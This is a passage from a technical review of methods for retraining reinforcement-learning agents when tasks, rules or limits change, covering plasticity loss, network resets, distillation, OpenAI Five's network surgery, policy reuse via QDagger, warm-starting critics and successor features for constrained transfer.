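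To find out how common such failures are, the researchers chose 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch and sorted them by name into eight groups, such as Door, Push and Sweep. They tested 39 pairings of a first and a second group, with ten random seeds and both algorithms, for 780 two-task runs. In each run the agent trained on one task and then the other, and the researchers compared its success on the second task with that of an agent trained on it from scratch.

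Negative transfer was common and generally worse with PPO than with SAC. It also depended on the tasks and their order. With SAC, Push tasks did little harm to later tasks but were learned worse when they came second. Sweep tasks both harmed later tasks and were learned worse when second, while Plate tasks rarely showed either effect. These are group averages, and individual tasks within a group differ because two tasks with similar names can require quite different movements.

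These results look worse than those of the earlier transfer tests by Wołczyk and colleagues, in which reusing a SAC critic usually helped. The studies used different sets of tasks and different scores, which may partly explain the gap. The output layer may also matter, because the critic in the earlier tests did better when its output layer was replaced, while Ahn and colleagues retrained the whole old network.

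### A fresh learner for every task

Ahn and colleagues' solution, Reset and Distill, separates learning a new task from remembering the old ones. It uses one network for each job:

1. Train a learner, with its own actor and critic, on the current task.
2. Let the trained actor, now an expert, collect a million steps of experience, recording its action probabilities.
3. Train a second actor to imitate the expert on these steps, and at the same time to imitate earlier experts on stored samples of their work.
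4. Store 10,000 of the new samples for later use.
5. Reset the learner's actor and critic to random weights and start on the next task.

The second actor, π, never interacts with the environment. It minimises

L = E_new[ KL(π_expert ‖ π) ] + E_old[ KL(π ‖ π_old) ]

where the first average covers the new expert's steps and the second covers the stored samples. The order of the divergence differs between the two terms only because the researchers followed two earlier conventions.

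They tested the method on sequences of eight tasks. In the hard sequence, six of the seven task changes had caused negative transfer in the two-task tests. For the random sequence, they chose eight tasks at random and shuffled them. The table gives the average difference in success rate from an agent trained from scratch, in percentage points. Forgetting is how far the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by the end, also in percentage points.

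| Method | Hard: SAC | Hard: PPO | Random: SAC | Random: PPO | Forgetting, hard: SAC | Forgetting, hard: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | −50 | −62 | −19 | −43 | 50 | 33 |
| EWC | −46 | −68 | −26 | −38 | 51 | 28 |
| Imitation on stored states | −51 | −61 | −28 | −44 | 0 | 4 |
| Reset and Distill | −4 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 3 |

Imitation on stored states preserved old skills here, as it did for the robot arm in the four-job experiment, but the agents learned the new tasks as badly as they did under plain retraining. Under plain retraining, the PPO agents learned fewer tasks than the SAC agents and so had less to forget, which means their lower apparent forgetting isn't evidence that PPO retains skills better.

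Reset and Distill scores close to zero on transfer almost by design, because each of its learners is trained from scratch. This keeps old training from doing harm but also from helping, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The more informative result is that one network could then imitate eight experts with hardly any loss.

A further test suggests that the old network's internal features can hinder even a newly reset learner. An earlier method, Progress and Compress, also trains a separate learner, but gives it those features as extra inputs. When Ahn and colleagues ran this method on the three-task sequence, the learner struggled with push-wall even when they reset its weights first, and succeeded only when they also removed the connection to the old features. A newly reset learner doesn't start with the old policy's behavior, so that policy's limited exploration probably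 isn't the whole explanation.

### Equally good policies that improve by different amounts

Some agents learn first offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, and then online, by acting and learning from the results. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer offline stage makes an agent worse at learning online.

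One experiment used a simulated ant in a maze and gave the agents 250,000, 500,000, 1 million or 2 million offline updates, with 20 random seeds. All four groups reached similar scores offline. Online, the agents improved less the longer they had trained offline, and those with 1 or 2 million updates hardly improved. The offline scores alone would have given an engineer no reason to prefer the agents with less training.

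The researchers also tracked the fraction of active units, the share of hidden units with an output above zero, averaged over states and layers. This fraction kept falling after the offline score had levelled off, and agents that started the online stage with a higher fraction tended to improve more.

Their method, REFIT, replaces the actor between the two stages:

1. Keep the old actor as a teacher and create a new actor with random weights.
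2. Freeze a random half of the units in each layer of the new actor.
3. Train the other half for 100,000 updates to give the same actions as the teacher in the recorded states.
4. Unfreeze everything and start online training with the new actor and the old critic.

In the third step, the new actor minimises the squared difference between its action and the teacher's:

L = E[ ‖π_new(s) − π_teacher(s)‖² ], for recorded states s

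The unfrozen units have to reproduce the teacher's behaviour despite the random outputs of the frozen ones. The new actor then starts online training with roughly the old skill and half of its weights still at their initial values.

Huang and colleagues added REFIT to IQL and Cal-QL, two standard algorithms for two-stage training, and tested them on 16 walking, maze and manipulation tasks. After 300,000 online steps, REFIT had raised the total score by 35% with IQL, from 826 to 1,119, and by 20% with Cal-QL, from 831 to 1,000. With IQL, scores rose on every task, although one puzzle task, which went from 25 to 99, accounted for a quarter of the gain. With Cal-QL, scores fell on three tasks, including one that dropped from 65 to 51.

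The researchers then measured what each part of the method contributed, using IQL on six tasks:

| Actor at the start of online training | Total score |
|---|---|
| Old actor | 362 |
| New actor with random weights | 402 |
| New actor that imitated the old one | 445 |
| New actor that imitated the old one with half its units frozen | 472 |

Even an actor reset to random weights ended up performing better overall than the old actor, though not on every task. It had to relearn its behaviour, but the old critic guided it. Adding imitation then improved performance by about as much as the reset had, and freezing added somewhat less.

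Fresh weights seem to be essential. In another version, the researchers created no new actor but froze part of the original one during offline training and unfroze it for the online stage. On one running task, this version scored 14.7, compared with 46.3 for REFIT and 13.8 for the unmodified algorithm.

### What the measures can't settle

Inactive units may contribute to poor learning or only accompany it. In the maze experiment, longer offline training changed the critic and the size of the weights as well as the number of active units. REFIT replaces only the actor, so its gains are good evidence that the actor was part of the problem. But a new actor differs from an old one in many ways, including smaller weights and more active units.

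A low fraction of active units doesn't imply that any are dead. If each unit responds to a different fifth of the states, only 20% are active at a time, but all of them are useful.

Other evidence counts against a single cause. Dohare and colleagues trained a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, on a long series of digit-recognition tasks. It lost more plasticity than a network without dropout, even though dormant units, weight size and rank were similar in both. Maheshwari and colleagues cite earlier work that found counterexamples for every proposed measure, and conclude that the cause of plasticity loss is still unknown.

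Researchers can also directly test a network's ability to learn. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random offsets to a network's current outputs and trained it briefly to match the new targets. They measured plasticity as the share of the initial error that this training removed, so a drop in error from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a plasticity of 0.8. They applied this measure to SAC agents learning three simulated movement tasks with noisy sensors and motors.

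Periodic resets helped under sensor noise on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. In the most difficult conditions, the main problem was the critic's runaway value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, a distinction that a reward curve alone would not have shown.

The replay buffer can slow learning too. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that after k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the buffer, and so of the training data. If the critic's targets are otherwise stable, the initial gradient for learning from that episode is correspondingly small. They sample recent steps more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age to a minimum. This improved several algorithms without any resets. It could be especially useful after the rules change.

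### Low randomness can look like lost plasticity

A policy that has become too predictable gathers little evidence about better actions. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can also destabilise training. They studied PPO with policies that choose an average action μ and add random noise with standard deviation σ. For a single action a, the logarithm of its probability is, apart from terms that don't depend on μ,

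log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²)

The slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a typical action is about σ away from μ, the slope is about 1/σ in size, and the curvature is 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the slope becomes about 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times as large. A previously safe learning rate can then make training overshoot and damage the network. Grieco and colleagues prove similar results for PPO's full objective under some assumptions, and measurements on a simulated robot arm roughly matched them.

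They then repeated the slippery-ant experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. Under standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, while L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation both kept σ higher. When they forced σ in standard PPO to follow the same course as in the L2 runs, the results were comparable to L2's, with no penalty on the weights.

They also tested the final policies without random noise, as engineers often do when deploying a robot. Continual backpropagation then scored 20% lower than L2, although it had scored higher than L2 in Dohare and colleagues' comparison, which included noise.

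Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ fully explains why these remedies work. Their evidence is good for L2 but weaker for continual backpropagation, since they did not test standard PPO with the σ from those runs. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from exploration and how much from unstable training. When they reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the ant no longer collapsed, but its reward stalled a little above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. This suggests that stable training wasn't enough without exploration, although the small learning rates might also have slowed learning.

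Another of their experiments better separates the effect of the network's weights from the effect of its randomness. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to reach target positions, then locked the joint at its base and continued training. Some agents kept the σ they had learned, with or without a small reward for entropy. For others, the researchers reset σ to 1 without resetting the weights. The agents with the reset σ had solved the new task after 100 rounds of training, and the rest did far worse. The difference also appeared on a real arm, where the researchers tested one typical policy per method on 50 targets. The old weights were good enough to learn the new task once the agents' actions became more varied, even though the agents that kept the old σ looked as if they had lost the ability to learn.

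A low σ can't explain all of the failures. Huang and colleagues checked whether REFIT worked only because a new actor behaves more randomly. When they copied the old actor's σ into the new one, the total score on four tasks fell only from 272 to 268. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments with PPO, negative transfer was severe even though the settings kept σ from falling below 0.5. An engineer whose agent has stopped learning could still try raising σ first, since that takes much less effort than replacing the network.

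### What a reset costs

A full reset erases the agent's skills along with whatever was wrong with its weights. PPO keeps little past experience, so a reset PPO agent is back where it started, as Dohare and colleagues note. An agent with a large replay buffer can relearn from stored experience, but it performs badly until it does. After a reset, a warehouse robot would no longer have any of the habits that kept it within its limit on near misses.

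Maheshwari and colleagues designed AltNet to avoid this drop in performance. It trains two networks from the same replay buffer, but only one acts at a time. At fixed intervals, the algorithm resets the acting network and the two swap roles, so a newly reset network never controls the agent. On simulated movement tasks, AltNet scored 38% higher than SAC and 12% higher than ordinary periodic resets, averaged over the course of training. Shrinking the two networks so that together they were the size of one made almost no difference.

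Reset and Distill avoids the drop by keeping its second actor, but it has to learn every task from scratch, which took 3 million steps per task in the robot-arm experiments. Distillation then needs new experience from the expert. Ahn and colleagues found that reusing the learner's replay buffer could make the imitation worse, because much of that data came from before the learner was an expert. Using fewer than a million new steps also reduced success, but cutting the stored samples from 10,000 to 1,000 per task made no noticeable difference.

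REFIT added much less training time, lengthening the whole run by only 6% in a timing test. It needs both a competent teacher and recorded states in which to imitate that teacher. Engineers who have kept the old network but none of its recorded states would have to collect some data first.

Resetting also gives up the head start that makes retraining attractive. The loss mattered little for tasks a robot arm could learn in a few million steps, but OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had trained for ten months before its engineers tested a restart.

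## Ten months of retraining in Dota 2, and a restart

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI trained an agent called OpenAI Five to play it from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 the agent beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

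*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which used copies of one network to control all five heroes on its team. The network had about 159 million weights by the end of training. At each step the network received about 16,000 values describing the game and typically chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. It learned with PPO, mostly by playing against itself.

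The agent and its task kept changing during training. The team started with a simplified game and gradually added heroes, items and actions. They also redesigned parts of the network, and the game's publisher released new versions with different rules. The team switched to the last of these versions only eight days before the match against OG. Training a new agent after every change would have been too expensive, so they retrained the same one through about twenty major changes.

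### Copying weights into a changed network

The team called their method surgery. It fits the old weights into a new network in such a way that the agent's behaviour stays the same. If E(s) is the list of inputs that describes game state s, the condition is

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)), for every state s

Most surgeries added inputs. For example, the team gave the agent timers for when certain monsters and bonuses would next appear. Suppose that a unit in the old network computes

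y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂

and the engineers add a timer, x₃. They give it a weight of zero:

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0·x₃

With x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, the unit's output is 1 both before and after the change, whatever the timer shows. If the timer had started with a random weight of 0.3, a reading of 20 would have raised the output from 1 to 7. Noise like this would make the agent play badly and cause large weight updates that destroy what it has learned.

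The network can still learn to use the timer even though the new weight starts at zero. The gradient for that weight is the gradient for y multiplied by x₃, which generally isn't zero. If the timer helps predict which actions lead to reward, training moves its weight away from zero.

The team gave new units inside the network random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as continual backpropagation does when it replaces idle units. At first, the new units therefore had no effect on the next layer. Setting both sets of weights to zero would also have preserved the agent's behaviour, but the gradients for both would then have been zero, so the weights would never have changed.

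This didn't work for the largest change. The core of the network was an LSTM, a layer with a memory, whose outputs feed back into it at the next step. When the team doubled it from 2,048 to 4,096 units, this feedback prevented them from keeping the new units separate from the old ones. They instead gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

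After each surgery, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours. This gave the optimiser's running averages time to adjust to the new network before any weights changed. The team also had to perform surgery on old versions of the agent, which served as opponents in a fifth of the training games. If a surgery weakened these versions, they would stay weaker opponents for the rest of training.

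The engineers originally worked out by hand which weights to copy. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs interact with which weights. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, their program copied 98.68% of the weights. They left open how to continue training without disrupting the copied weights.

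### Phasing in new rules

Surgery can preserve an agent's behavior, but not its performance under different rules. After some changes, such as new versions of the game, the old policy still played well enough to adapt smoothly. Where possible, though, the team introduced changes gradually, slowly raising the share of training games that used the new rule from 0% to 100%. If the agent's skill rating fell along the way, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

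The Dota 2 team learned the value of gradual changes from buyback, an action that lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script had controlled it. When the team handed control to the network all at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. The team thought it would probably have recovered, but only after repeating a lot of expensive training.

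With a gradual change, most games still follow the old rules while the agent learns the new action, so its old strategy keeps earning rewards. The stored steps in the robot arm's replay buffer similarly protected its skills. A gradual change requires engineers to run the old conditions alongside the new ones, which is easy in a game but may be impossible once a real robot's joint has seized.

### What surgery handled badly

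Surgery could add parts to the network but could rarely remove them, because removing a part usually changes the agent's behaviour. The network therefore kept obsolete inputs, which the team held constant.

A leftover from an early experiment made the agent worse. The team had varied how much each hero valued its teammates' rewards, and had given the network 128 learned numbers to represent this setting. They soon abandoned the experiment but left the numbers in place. Much later, someone discovered by accident that with zeros in their place, the agent won about 55% of games against the unmodified version. In principle, training could have made an equivalent correction elsewhere in the network. The team suspect it failed to do so because the zeros barely changed the reward, which also counted things like collecting resources, even though the agent won more often.

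Surgery also depends on the old and new networks being similar. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* points out that surgery can't turn a network without memory into one with memory, or a policy into an agent that chooses actions by estimating their values. The Dota 2 team also made many unsuccessful attempts at surgery, which they left out of their list of major changes.

### Rerun

After the match, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights. They used the final version of the game, the final network and a simplified training schedule based on what they had learned. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. That was about 20% of the roughly 770 petaflop/s-days OpenAI Five had used by the time it beat OG. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version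 of OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it.

The restart could use the final settings from the beginning only because ten months of experiments had produced them. Surgery also gave the team a strong agent throughout those months for testing changes that matter only at a high level of play. The restart therefore doesn't show that the team should have trained from scratch all along.

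Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison because they would probably have made fewer changes without surgery. Even so, ten months of retraining plus one restart took about a year, far less than 40 months.

The more worrying result is that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Its long history may have damaged the network's ability to learn, or left it with habits that further training couldn't shift. But the two agents differed in other ways:

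- Rerun trained entirely on the final version of the game, while OpenAI Five had only 17 days on it.
- OpenAI Five went through many experimental settings, some of which the team later reversed.
- OpenAI Five's learning rate ended at a fifth of the lowest rate that Rerun used, which may have slowed its later progress.

There was also only one run of each kind. A better test would give the old network and a fresh one the same amount of further training under identical settings.

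Restarting caused a new problem with one item, the Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, where the enemy can pick it up. When the team trained from scratch with all the items available, the agents began to use the Rapier and got worse, but they kept improving when it was banned. Gradual retraining seems to have helped OpenAI Five avoid this problem, possibly because it received the Rapier only after the team had made its heroes share their rewards fully. Without full sharing, a hero that lost the item could lose reward to a teammate as well as to an enemy, which may have made rewards too variable for the critic to predict.

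### Passing on the policy instead of the weights

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* proposes making reuse routine in research, with methods that don't depend on the design of the old network. In its main experiments, an old policy teaches a new agent, the student, which learns the value of each action. The student may have a different network and learn with a different algorithm. It must stop depending on the teacher during training, which the paper calls weaning. Otherwise, a project that replaced its agent several times would have to keep every earlier agent.

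The paper's method, QDagger, minimises

L = L_TD − λₜ E[ Σₐ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s) ]

Here π_T is the teacher's policy and π is the student's, with each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/τ) for a temperature τ. The first term is the usual squared error in the student's value estimates, Q. The second term makes the student imitate the teacher. (The paper prints it with a plus sign, which would push the student away from the teacher.)

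Training has three stages:

1. The student learns from the teacher's stored experience, using both terms.
2. It then acts for itself and learns from its own experience. The teacher still supplies its action probabilities for the states the student visits, but the weight λₜ shrinks.
3. Once λₜ reaches zero, the student learns from reward alone.

The weight can shrink linearly or according to how close the student's score is to the teacher's. In the main Atari experiment, it reached zero after 6 million of the 10 million training frames.

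Weaning the student off the teacher is hard because the imitation term distorts the student's values. Suppose the warehouse robot's aisle is worth 10 and the outside route 7, and a teacher takes the aisle 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the student matches the teacher exactly only if it values the aisle 4.6 points above the outside route, but the true gap is 3. If the teacher preferred the outside route, the imitation and reinforcement-learning terms would push the student's values in opposite directions. Either way, the values have to readjust when the imitation stops.

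The researchers suggest that this inconsistency explains why two earlier methods, including kickstarting, the most successful remedy in NetHack, got much worse when the student was weaned off the teacher. But QDagger combines the same two kinds of loss, so the inconsistency alone can't explain why it coped better. QDagger differs from kickstarting mainly in its first stage, when the student learns from the teacher's own experience before it starts to act.

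### Atari games and balloons

The Atari teacher was a DQN agent, a standard value-learning design, trained for 400 million frames on each of ten games, at a week per run. The students used the same algorithm but trained for only 10 million frames. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, students trained from scratch reached about 0.4. QDagger was the only method tested that exceeded 1, and its students beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

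The researchers then used QDagger to pass a DQN policy to a student with a much larger network and a better algorithm. The student overtook its teacher within 5 million frames and stayed ahead of an identical agent trained from scratch throughout the 50-million-frame comparison. In another test, a student that kept imitating its teacher at full strength improved on the teacher but soon levelled off, while one weaned off its teacher continued to improve.

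A head start didn't always lead to a better final result. For the first 10 million steps on a simulated humanoid running task, the student scored higher than an agent trained from scratch, but their scores then converged.

Ordinary fine-tuning was also hard to beat when the old network was suitable. The balloon experiments simulated stratospheric balloons, which steer by moving up or down into winds that blow in different directions. The old network, which served as the teacher, had trained for 40 days on a large computer system. The new agents trained for 10 to 12 hours each, and none of those trained from scratch matched the teacher. With QDagger, one new design matched it and another surpassed it, but fine-tuning the old network gave the best result. The researchers think this is because the old network had trained on a wider geographical region than the new agents.

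These experiments changed the agent's design, not its goals or safety limits. If the rules had also changed, the student would first have imitated habits that didn't suit the new rules. Weaning it off imitation should help it abandon these habits, but only if it is still trying other actions when the imitation ends.

### A good policy with an untrained critic

Engineers sometimes have a good policy but no critic, for example because the policy learned by imitating people. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus found in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* that keeping that policy as the actor and training a new critic can quickly ruin it.

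They trained agents on four simulated walking and running tasks with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. They copied only the actor into a new agent and let it act unchanged for 50,000 steps while the new critic learned. When they allowed the actor to change, its performance fell sharply in most cases and took about 500,000 steps to recover, though this was still faster than training from scratch. Copying the old critic or replay buffer as well made the drop smaller.

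TD3 improves the actor by shifting its actions in whatever direction the critic rates more highly. But the new critic has been trained almost entirely on the old policy's actions. Suppose a warehouse robot always drives at about 1 metre per second and earns a reward of 10 per trip. The critic learns to predict 10 for this speed, but its data don't determine what it predicts for 2 metres per second. If it happens to predict 11, the actor speeds up, and the robot may crash.

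To check this explanation, the researchers compared the critic's rating of the policy's action with its ratings of randomly altered versions of that action. For a strong policy on the cheetah running task, the fully trained old critic rated the policy's action above 95% of the alternatives on average. The new critic rated it above only 52%, so its ratings barely distinguished a good action from a randomly altered one.

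Recovery is slow because the first updates take the agent into unfamiliar states, where the critic has no useful experience. Better policies also tended to lose more performance, because their higher rewards gave the critic larger values and steeper slopes, which made the harmful first updates bigger.

To fix this, the researchers use the same comparison to set how much the actor relies on the critic. The actor mostly imitates the old policy at first, and the weight α on the critic's estimates rises as the critic learns to rate the policy's own actions above the alternatives. If α starts at 0.0001, it is 0.01 when the critic rates the policy's action above 75% of the alternatives, and 1 when it rates the action above all of them. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on the cheetah task.

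| Starting policy's score | Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | New critic, no remedy | −589 | 9,626 |
| About 4,000 | With remedy | 2,690 | 8,521 |
| About 10,000 | New critic, no remedy | −1,084 | 11,381 |
| About 10,000 | With remedy | 7,393 | 10,875 |

The remedy prevented the collapse but slightly lowered the best score. For a real robot, this is probably a good tradeoff, since a score below zero could mean a broken machine.

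### Preparing the critic before the actor changes

Later methods also give the critic time to adjust, which researchers call a warm-up. But Wexler and colleagues had already given their critic a warm-up of 50,000 steps, so this isn't always enough. The data the critic sees and any constraints on the actor also matter.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept both the old actor and the old critic. Their agents had learned from recorded data with methods that deliberately give unfamiliar actions low values. These low values cause problems when retraining starts without the recorded data. If the next action is worth 8 but the critic rates it at 2, a step with a reward of 1 appears to be worth 3 instead of 9. Training then passes the error back to earlier steps, and the values keep falling. On a simulated kitchen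 task, two standard methods fell to almost no successes and never recovered.

To solve this, the researchers let the old policy act for a 5,000-step warm-up before changing any weights, then trained with SAC on this and later experience. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. On a real robot arm, the method improved a peg-insertion policy from 13 successes in 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. Keeping the old critic sped up learning in maze tasks, where the recorded data covered a wide range of situations, but made little difference in some other tasks.

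In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the opposite and started with a new critic. They trained it on recorded data for 10,000 updates, which took about 30 seconds. This matched or beat keeping the old critic on five groups of simulated manipulation tasks. With one algorithm, it raised the success rate on one puzzle from under 40% to about 70%. It gave no consistent gain on another benchmark.

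Two differences in training may explain why Li and colleagues didn't see the collapse that Wexler and colleagues observed. Li and colleagues warmed up the critic on large recorded datasets rather than on one policy's recent actions, and most of their agents kept an imitation term that held the actor near the recorded behaviour. Either difference could have prevented the damage, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

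Wexler and colleagues saw no such drop with PPO, which learns from the results of actions the agent has taken and doesn't use the critic to rate untried ones. But a new critic can still cause problems for PPO. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), whose training also relies on the critic's estimates for states, reports that a language-model agent collapsed immediately when its critic started from random weights. A warm-up prevented this, and so did setting the critic's initial estimates to a suitable constant. In *EVPO* (2026), PPO learned two puzzle games better when the critic trained alone for 200 steps first. Ignoring the critic's estimates for the first 25 to 50 steps also helped.

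With SAC, a warm-up can even make training fail. *Policy Decorator* (2024) reports that the temperature and the critic's loss exploded when the critic trained first and the temperature was tuned automatically. A likely reason is that the actor's weights are frozen, so if its entropy is below the target, the algorithm keeps raising the temperature without making the actor more random. Fixing the temperature during the warm-up didn't reliably prevent this, as training still diverged in three of six runs once the researchers let the temperature adjust again. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the divergence was worse when the temperature started higher.

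Engineers can also discard both networks and keep only the data. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Adapting Agile Locomotion Skills by Transferring Experience*, tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that could jump hurdles or walk on its hind legs. They changed its surroundings in five ways, including icy ground and low gravity. A new network, trained on equal shares of old and new experience, relearned the skills within 100,000 steps. Keeping the old actor's weights as well gave the robot a better start, but sometimes a worse final result. Keeping the weights without the old data worked less well. The same movements now had different effects, so the old data was inaccurate, but it still contained examples of how to jump and balance.

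## Re-scoring stored policies when rewards or limits change

An ordinary critic estimates one number for each action, which combines what will happen next with how much it is worth. If engineers change the reward or the hazard penalty, the critic has to relearn this number, even though the robot's actions still have the same effects. An agent that stores its predictions of what will happen separately from what those outcomes are worth can keep the predictions and recompute only the worth.

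Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features of that step, such as whether the robot delivered a crate or entered a hazard zone:

r = φ · w

Here φ is the list of features and w the list of reward weights. With a discount γ on later rewards, the value of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π is

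Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ are the expected totals of each feature. An algorithm can learn them the way it learns a critic, with one estimate per feature instead of one for reward. They depend on the policy and its environment but not on w, so when w changes, the agent multiplies the same totals by the new weights. SAC-I's separate critics also kept old values apart from new ones, but the bomb critic had to learn its values from experience.

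Suppose the warehouse robot has stored two policies, A and B, with the following undiscounted totals for a whole shift. The detour is a way of working that neither policy follows.

| Way of working | Deliveries | Hazard entries | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 2 per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Policy B | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Detour (not stored) | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 8 |

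With no penalty, policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 7. With a penalty of 2, A scores 2 and B scores 5, so the robot can switch to B immediately without new learning.

This works only if the features cover what the new rule is about. If the engineers decide that passing a forklift counts as a hazard, but no feature records forklifts, no choice of weights can express the rule.

### Choosing among stored policies at every step

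The robot doesn't have to follow one stored policy for the whole shift. In each state, it can score every action under every stored policy and take the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

This is called generalised policy improvement. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, it falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

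The combined policy can also be better than any single one. Suppose the robot works in the south hall first and then in the north hall. With a penalty of 2, A scores −2 in the south and 4 in the north, while B scores 2.5 in each. The robot scores 6.5 if it acts like B in the south and like A in the north, compared with 5 if it acts like B in both.

The detour would score 8, but the theorem guarantees only 5. When the robot considers a first step into the detour, it scores that step as if it would follow A or B afterwards. If both policies would then turn back, the step looks like a waste of time. The robot might still find part of the detour, but this isn't guaranteed.

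The robot would not miss the detour if its set of stored policies were complete enough. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) proves that generalised policy improvement is optimal for any reward weights if the stored policies include an optimal one for every weighting. During earlier training, the robot would therefore need to have learned and stored a policy that takes the detour.

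With a smaller collection, the loss depends on how close the new task is to an old one. Barreto and colleagues prove that the agent's value is below the best possible by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list and the wⱼ are the reward weights of the tasks the agent has already solved. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, instead measure closeness by the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards for any action. Such bounds are loose. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 200, so with φ_max = 1, a change of only 0.1 in the reward weights allows a loss of 20.

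The method did much better in practice than this suggests. In the 2016 experiments, an agent collected objects in four connected rooms, and the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. The researchers also trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and it improved at reaching eight others that it had never practised, but they had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it didn't have to discover what might matter.

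### Putting a price on a limit

A cost limit adds another unknown, because the engineers specify how many hazard entries to allow, not how much each one should count against a delivery. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, extended the method to this case. Their algorithm, SFT-CoP, gives the cost its own weights on the same features. If w_r are the reward weights and w_c the cost weights, an action's score under a stored policy is

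ψ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψ(s, a) · w_c

where λ is the price of cost, or Lagrange multiplier. SPACE trains a new policy near an old one, whereas SFT-CoP can use its stored policies as they are. It estimates the price from them too:

1. Start with a price of zero.
2. Score each stored policy at this price and select the best.
3. Raise the price if the selected policy's cost is above the limit, or lower it if the cost is below, but never go below zero.
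4. Repeat with smaller and smaller changes.

(In the third step, the paper's formula uses the reward in place of the cost, which is evidently a misprint.)

Suppose the limit is 2.5 hazard entries per shift. A scores higher when the penalty per entry is below 1 but breaks the limit, while B scores higher when the penalty is above 1 and stays well within the limit. The algorithm therefore settles at 1, where both policies score 6. The agent doesn't need to drive on the new task if it knows the new weights and has good estimates of the stored totals.

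This price is right only for the stored policies. If the robot also had a policy for the detour, it would make the best use of the full limit by mixing A with the detour, and the price would be (10 − 9)/(4 − 0.5), or about 0.29. A missing policy can therefore make the estimated price wrong, which affects how the robot scores every action.

Feng and colleagues prove a bound that includes this error. Let the new task have weights w_r and w_c and a correct price λ*, and let a prime mark the same quantities for an old task. If the agent uses an estimated price λ̃, its loss is at most

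2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max‖w_r − w_r′‖ + φ_max‖λ*w_c − λ′w_c′‖ + |λ* − λ̃| + ε(1 + λ̃)] + 2τ|λ* − λ′|

for whichever old task makes this smallest. The paper states the limit as a minimum τ on total safety rather than a maximum on cost, so w_c in this formula holds weights on safety. The old task thus has to resemble the new one in its reward, its safety rule and its price of cost, and the estimated price has to be accurate.

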